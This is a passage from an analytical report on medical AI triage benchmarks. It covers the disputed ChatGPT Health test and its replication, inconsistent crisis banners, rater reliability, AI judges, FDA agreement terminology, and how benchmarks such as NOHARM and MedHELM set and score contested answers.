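| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Results on the original prompts were mixed, which weakens what looks like strong support for OpenAI's objection. On the vignettes without measurements, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 asthma variants and all 16 ketoacidosis variants, even when forced to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. In the ketoacidosis case, Opus recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a misleading remark, but in only one of the eight with one. Removing the answer format from the original prompts did not consistently help, and sometimes made the models' advice less urgent.

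The later experiment is more informative because it used all 60 original vignettes and changed one thing at a time. Six models answered the original prompt, the same text without the answer format, a rewrite in a patient's own words, and that rewrite with an instruction to answer with a single letter. A physician checked the rewrites, and two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

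| Prompt and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84% | 21% |

The models now scored worse with free text, especially on emergencies, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their March version's general claim that natural conversation improves AI triage.

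The judges gave a C to every free-text answer they classified as under-triage. When the patient with diabetes had no laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a clinician the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. No letter meant "today", so the judges had to choose between C and D, and they often chose C. But when the same six models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time.

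Each format produced a new answer, so the models may have recommended less urgent care when they wrote freely. Or they may have given the same advice both times, and only the scoring changed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A test that ends after one message can't show what the models would have recommended next.

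*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about why the format matters, using the same cases with three small open-weight models. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity on the vignette whether the case was labelled an emergency, about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. The format's effect on accuracy also depended on the model. With patient-style messages, the smallest model was 17 percentage points more accurate in free text than in multiple choice, but the other two were 10 and 7 points more accurate in multiple choice. It is uncertain whether these findings apply to much larger models.

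A physician on the replication team also reviewed a small sample of free-text answers without seeing the AI judges' labels, and considered C appropriate and safe for one answer about asthma and one about ketoacidosis, each without measurements. In a follow-up on 15 disputed answers, the same physician chose a level within the original range only six times. This suggests that other clinicians would dispute some of the original labels. But it was a single reviewer who co-wrote a critical paper, and the answers were chosen partly because they were difficult, so the results can't show how common such disagreement would be.

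### Failures that remain

The answer format doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's result for the asthma patient with measurements. On the basic variant of the original prompt, ChatGPT Health chose C, while the six models in the replication, given the same facts and the same four answer letters, chose D in all 12 runs. Their agreement shows that the prompt didn't force them to choose C, though it doesn't prove that D is right.

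Fraile Navarro and colleagues compare their 17% with a rate of 25% for ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged one of the basic variants of the four emergency vignettes. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because the basic variant of asthma without measurements was the only one of 16 for which it chose D.

The ketoacidosis result is the most serious triage error that doesn't depend on a doubtful label. ChatGPT Health had laboratory results that met the diagnostic criteria, but in 5 of 16 replies it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All six other models sent this patient to the emergency department every time, in every format. One case can't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that ChatGPT Health could make a dangerous mistake even with clear information.

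In the study's cases involving suicidal thoughts, some replies triggered a banner with details of a US crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the risk of suicide. This inconsistency is a fault whether C or D was the correct answer.

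After adding more scenarios, the researchers found that the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, so the claim that it appears inconsistently is well supported. They also describe the pattern as inverted, because the banner appeared more often for lower-risk patients, who had not identified a method. This second claim is not well supported. The banner appeared in 23 of 96 replies about active suicidal thoughts without a method and 16 of 96 with one, but all 23 came from a single scenario. In their reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

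These results all describe the product in January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. In June, OpenAI said that its new free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. In July, it rolled out a new health section in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Neither change shows whether the January failures persist. Anyone with access could rerun the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, but new cases of the same conditions would be a better test, because the originals have been public since February and a newer model may have been trained on them.

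## How should a safety benchmark with contested answers be built and read?

Designers of new safety benchmarks can avoid some of the disputes that followed the ChatGPT Health test, mostly by planning how to collect clinicians' answers and keeping all of them.

### Before anyone rates a case

The designer should first write down whether the right answer is the level the written rules assign, the level a panel would choose, or the advice that would serve the patient best. Each definition needs different evidence. Someone who knows the rules can check an answer against them, but estimating what clinicians would choose requires a reasonably large panel. Judging what is best for the patient requires estimates of risk and a decision about which burdens count.

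In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) present NOHARM, a benchmark that tests AI advice on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. They explicitly told the physicians who rated possible actions to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore costs and strain on the health system. In a triage benchmark with the same rule, a wasted evening in the emergency department would count for little, so clinicians would probably refer more borderline patients.

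The raters should be people who give the kind of advice being tested. For a chatbot that people use at home, that means family doctors and telephone triage nurses as well as emergency physicians, who mostly see patients who decided to come in. A mixed panel is also less likely to share one profession's habits. Many studies choose raters less carefully. The review *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* found 33 studies that scored AI against human labels. Clinicians supplied the labels in 22, and trained non-experts, such as medical students and researchers, supplied them in 10. A non-expert can check whether a note mentions a fever, but shouldn't decide how urgently the child needs care.

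### Collecting the answers

Each clinician should first answer alone, without seeing the AI's advice, so that a persuasive colleague can't make a divided panel look unanimous. The panel can then discuss the cases its members disagree on, and the designer should keep the answers from before and after the discussion.

Clinicians should also rate some vignettes twice, a few weeks apart. Suppose two clinicians agree on 70% of vignettes. If clinicians repeat their answers only 70% of the time, the disagreement is mostly occasion noise, and more raters will help. If they repeat their answers 95% of the time, they hold stable but different views, and more raters will only measure the split more precisely. Borgohain and Mariathas consider this kind of test the highest priority for future research on physician disagreement.

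The designer should add any missing details to a case before calling it contested. The specialists who reviewed NOHARM's cases adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may have made the cases easier for both physicians and AI. A triage benchmark can avoid this trade-off by keeping both versions, using the incomplete one to test whether the AI asks for the missing fact and the complete one to test how it handles a close decision.

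Finally, the designer should publish every vote so that others can recalculate the scores under a different rule. As Gitau points out, a majority label does not show that a case was borderline.

But developers can train their models on published answers, so Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the answers to the public cases and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the main test showed that pattern. A designer can still publish how many votes on the private cases were unanimous or split without revealing which cases they were.

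### How many raters are enough?

Suppose each clinician's rating is the case's real urgency plus a random error. The reliability of one rater, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Averaging the ratings of k clinicians leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the variance of the errors by k. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

Reliability of the average = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

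If r is 0.43, three raters have a reliability of 1.29 / 1.86, or 0.69, and ten have 4.3 / 4.87, or 0.88.

| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The bottom row roughly matches the 34 Swedish ambulance nurses, whose alpha was 0.60. The top row comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), in which clinicians rated AI replies with a reported agreement of 0.43. That statistic is the reliability of two clinicians' average rating, so a single clinician's would be only about 0.27. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a designer would need six raters if a single clinician's reliability were 0.43, but eleven if it is 0.27.

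Agreement can be lower still. *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth* (Lee, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study from June 2026 in which three of twelve clinicians scored each AI reply on a four-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, which implies a reliability of 0.25 to 0.43 for the average of three scores. Agreement became respectable when the researchers reduced the scale to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A simpler question can therefore help as much as extra raters, though the Swedish nurses' alpha fell when researchers merged four colours into two.

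Additional raters are most useful on vignettes near the line between emergency and non-emergency. A designer with a limited budget could ask three clinicians about every vignette and seven more about those on which the three disagree. The extra seven should also read a random sample of the vignettes on which the three agree, because three clinicians can easily make the same mistake.

The formula helps only if the disagreement is random error around one answer. If half of all clinicians would send the patient with an 8% chance of an emergency to the emergency department now, and half would advise seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a panel of a hundred will estimate the average very reliably. But that average falls between the two levels and matches no option on the scale and no clinician's answer. High reliability means that another panel from the same group would give nearly the same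 average, which would also be true if every clinician overlooked the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide.

### Can AI judges replace the clinicians?

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many benchmarks use AI models to grade replies. For the open-ended tasks in MedHELM, a large collection of medical benchmarks, Bedi and colleagues used a jury of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Each model rated every reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the reply's score was the average of the nine ratings.

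To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated subsets of 56 replies on the same three criteria. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), describes this result as "beating clinician–clinician agreement" and the jury as a way to evaluate AI with little clinician time.

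That conclusion is too strong for the data. The jury's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and its two sets of replies gave opposite results:

| | Jury with clinicians | Between clinicians | Text similarity (BERTScore) with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (31 replies) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Answers to patients (25 replies) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| All 56 replies | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

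The comparison also favours the jury because Bedi and colleagues compared it with the average rating of two or more clinicians, but compared clinicians with each other one at a time. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.27, a clinician compared with the average of two others should score about 0.50 on the same statistic. By that estimate, the jury did about as well as a typical clinician or slightly worse.

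Matching clinicians' agreement with each other does not prove that a scoring method is correct, as the last column of the table shows. BERTScore measures how similar a reply's meaning is to that of a reference answer, not whether the medicine is sound, yet its agreement score was also slightly higher than the clinicians' with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the jury's result reflects greater consistency rather than better judgment. A jury could also agree with clinicians because both prefer long, confident replies.

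The journal version reports that seven juries of three models ranked the tested AIs similarly, with average correlations above 0.85. This makes it less likely that one unusual judge determined the ranking, but all seven juries could share the same bias. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which other AI judges barely agreed with each other (alpha of 0.04), although each was consistent with itself. No-Harm-Jury itself collected 99,715 scores on 2,849 replies, or 35 per reply, and an average of that many scores can be very stable and still be wrong.

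AI judges seem more dependable when they check something specific. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether a summary of a patient's records contained particular facts. Its kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlapped. In NOHARM, the AI grader only identifies which actions on a list a reply recommends. Its average kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians.

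In a triage benchmark, clinicians should therefore decide which levels are acceptable, and an AI judge should only identify which level a reply recommends. Even this can be difficult, as it was for replies that advised care "today" in the retest of the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Clinicians should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including every reply it counts as a missed emergency. Repeating the grading with a judge from another developer also helps. Wu and colleagues did this because a model may favour answers in its own style, and they found that judges from Anthropic and Google still gave OpenAI's models the highest scores.

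### Scoring and uncertainty

The designer should report clear and contested cases separately. A clear case could be one where at least nine of ten clinicians chose the same urgency level, provided the designer fixes that cut-off before testing any AI. For clear cases, the main result is the number of dangerous failures. For contested cases, it is more useful to report how often the AI and the clinicians each chose the less urgent answer.

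The designer should recalculate the results using other defensible answers, such as those of each clinician in turn or of the more cautious half of the panel. The under-triage rate in ChatGPT Health's published replies ranged from 3% to 70%, depending on which cases counted as emergencies. Readers should see such a range next to the main figure. A finding that holds for every reasonable set of answers is much stronger than one that depends on a single label.

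Margins of error should be based on the number of scenarios rather than the number of replies, because replies to versions of the same case tend to be right or wrong together. If n replies come in groups of m, and replies within a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as this number of independent cases:

Effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases that each appear in an original version and ten variants. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case, so the 1,100 tasks provide only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones. They correctly accounted for this by randomly resampling whole cases, with all their versions, 10,000 times and measuring how much the scores varied. With the same correlations, the 64 replies behind ChatGPT Health's 52% would be equivalent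 to only two to four separate emergencies. With so few, it is better to show each patient's results than to calculate a margin of error.

A benchmark also needs many scenarios to show that a failure is rare. If an AI makes no mistakes on n independent emergencies, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An AI that handles 30 emergencies correctly could therefore still miss one in ten. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 different emergencies with no mistakes. Sixteen variants of each of 19 patients would not be a substitute, because variants of the same patient are not independent.

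### Agreement or sensitivity?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long dealt with a similar problem in regulating diagnostic tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. A company that compares its test with anything else should report the same numbers as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity".

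In the earlier example of 2,000 vignettes, the AI's apparent sensitivity of 78% would be called its positive percent agreement. The FDA also warns that this figure depends on whose answers are the reference. With the AI as the reference, the clinicians' positive agreement was 71%, because they raised only 327 of its 460 alarms. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone, because it can be high when positive agreement is very low. It recommends publishing the full two-by-two table, with fractions as well as percentages.

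The new terms don't change the results, but they remind readers that both the AI and the physicians can be wrong. A headline that an AI "agreed with three physicians on 48% of the emergencies they identified" would be more accurate and less alarming than one that it "missed 52% of emergencies".

The FDA allows an expert panel to construct a reference standard from clinical criteria or a combination of tests, preferably before the study collects any specimens and always independently of the new test's results. A triage panel that wrote its criteria in advance might therefore have a case for using the term "sensitivity". The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health test could make this argument because they worked from guidelines. The argument would justify the term, but it would not settle whether the asthma patient without measurements needed the emergency department.

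The guidance also covers equivocal results. One option is to count them first as positive and then as negative, and report both figures. Suppose an AI sends 70 of 100 patients with emergencies to hospital, tells 10 to wait and tells 20 to go only if a home test is abnormal. Its positive agreement would be between 70% and 90%. Reporting that range is more informative than making a judge classify each conditional answer as positive or negative.

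These nonbinding recommendations concern applications to market diagnostic tests with two possible results, and they assume only one sample per patient. A benchmark with many variants of each vignette breaks that assumption, so its designer can use the terms but not the simple confidence intervals.

### What reporting guidelines require

Two newer guidelines apply more directly to AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that such studies should report. Of its 40 items, 14 are new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's results, and how the researchers handled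 indeterminate results. It also covers variation in accuracy, errors and fairness.

In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) say that researchers should describe the labelling instructions and the labellers' background and experience. Researchers should also report how many people labelled the data, what share of it more than one person labelled, and how well the labellers agreed. If AI models helped with the labelling, researchers should describe those too.

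A study could follow both guidelines and still have a poor reference standard, because they govern only what researchers disclose. An agreement statistic also isn't enough to recalculate a score or to tell where clinicians disagreed. A kappa of 0.60 could reflect disagreement about sore throats or about heart attacks, so the individual votes are worth publishing as well.

### How recent benchmarks set their answers

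| Benchmark | Source of the answers | Treatment of disagreement | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | Physicians write criteria for each conversation | Several physicians validated 34 shared criteria | AI model |
| MedHELM, open-ended tasks (2025) | Mostly reference answers from existing or new datasets | The jury averages its own ratings | Three AI models |
| NOHARM (2025, revised 2026) | Three physicians rate each possible action | Harm is severe only if all three rate it severe | AI models match replies to rated actions |
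| ChatGPT Health test (2026) | Three physicians use shared guidelines | They agree on one level or accept two neighbouring levels | None needed, because the AI chooses a letter |

NOHARM deals with disagreement most systematically. For each case, the physicians separately rated a long list of actions, such as ordering a particular test, from 1 to 9. An AI should recommend actions rated 7 to 9 and avoid those rated 1 to 3. Actions rated 4 to 6 are equivocal, so the AI can recommend or omit them without being counted as causing harm.

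Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, where agreement means that their three ratings were within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though they mean that leaving out the action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The 95.5% is good evidence that the physicians agreed about what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed about how dangerous a mistake would be.

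Unless all three physicians call a harm severe, the benchmark puts it in a lower category. This stops one unusually cautious physician from deciding the answer, but it can also downgrade harms that are severe. If each physician recognizes a severe harm 80% of the time, and they err independently, all three will recognize it only 51% of the time, while at least two will 90% of the time. The designer could report both the unanimous and the majority counts.

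The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the AIs. This stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that one severe harm is as bad as three moderate ones.

Each AI made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have been severely harmful in 37%. Most of the severe errors were omissions. The grader counts an action as omitted if the reply only implies it, so part of the error rate may reflect brevity. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as real-world rates of harm.

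NOHARM and the June 2026 study that Lee describes also reached opposite conclusions about which kind of AI is better. In NOHARM, specialized clinical tools that search medical sources outperformed general-purpose models. In the June study, the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in all three parts. The studies used different cases and product versions, which may explain the contrast, but they also defined a good answer differently. NOHARM checks replies against a list of actions that physicians rated in advance, while the June study used exam questions, HealthBench and clinicians' ratings of finished replies.

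### Reading a score near the level of human agreement

An AI that matches the panel about as often as clinicians match each other is not necessarily as good as they are. Suppose a benchmark has 120 clear vignettes and 80 contested ones:

| | Typical clinician | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on clear vignettes | 117 of 120 | 117 of 120 | 102 of 120 |
| Matches on contested vignettes | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 55 of 80 |
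| Overall | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

The second AI is better at predicting the majority on close calls, but it fails 18 clear vignettes, compared with 3 for the others. If some of those 18 are emergencies, it is much more dangerous. When a benchmark reports only the overall score, readers can't tell the two AIs apart.

A score well below the level of agreement among clinicians is easier to interpret, because their ordinary disagreement can't explain all of the gap. A score well above that level may only mean that the AI gives typical answers.

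### Reading a small gap between two models

Suppose one model scores 84% on 200 vignettes and another scores 81%. The models are both right or both wrong on 170 vignettes, so the gap comes from the other 30, where the first model gets 18 right and the second gets 12. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time.

The labels add further doubt. If three of those 18 vignettes are contested and another panel would have preferred the second model's answer, the models would be tied at 15 each. Before accepting a ranking, readers should look for a comparison on the same cases, with a margin of error for the difference. They should also check whether the order stays the same when other defensible answers are used as the key. Wu and colleagues made a paired comparison of the four clinical tools in NOHARM and found no statistically significant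 differences in severe errors.

### Reading a claim that an AI beats doctors

The meaning of a comparison between AI and doctors depends on which doctors took part, what they had to do and who decided what was right. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for assessing comparisons between tests, including those of AI with clinicians. The tool covers whether both sides judged the same cases or were randomly assigned them, and whether the people interpreting one test could see the other's results.

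NOHARM does well on several of these points. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians and the AIs received nearly identical instructions, and the same grader scored both. Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it but lower than leading models alone.

However, the cases were questions that generalists had found hard enough to send to specialists, and specialists helped set the answers. The score also rewards a complete written list, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician might handle in conversation without writing down. The scoring list began as suggestions from eight language models, so it may be more likely to include the kinds of action that AI models recommend. Physicians then rated every action, so this doesn't make the answers wrong, but it could make the list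 easier for an AI to cover. The result supports the claim that leading models wrote more complete plans than generalists on specialist questions, but the study did not test whether patients would do better with those plans.

A fair comparison for triage would give the AI and practising triage clinicians the same vignettes, answer options and chance to ask questions. A different group of clinicians should set the reference standard. The most useful results would be how many patients with clear emergencies each side told to wait, and how many with minor problems each sent to hospital.
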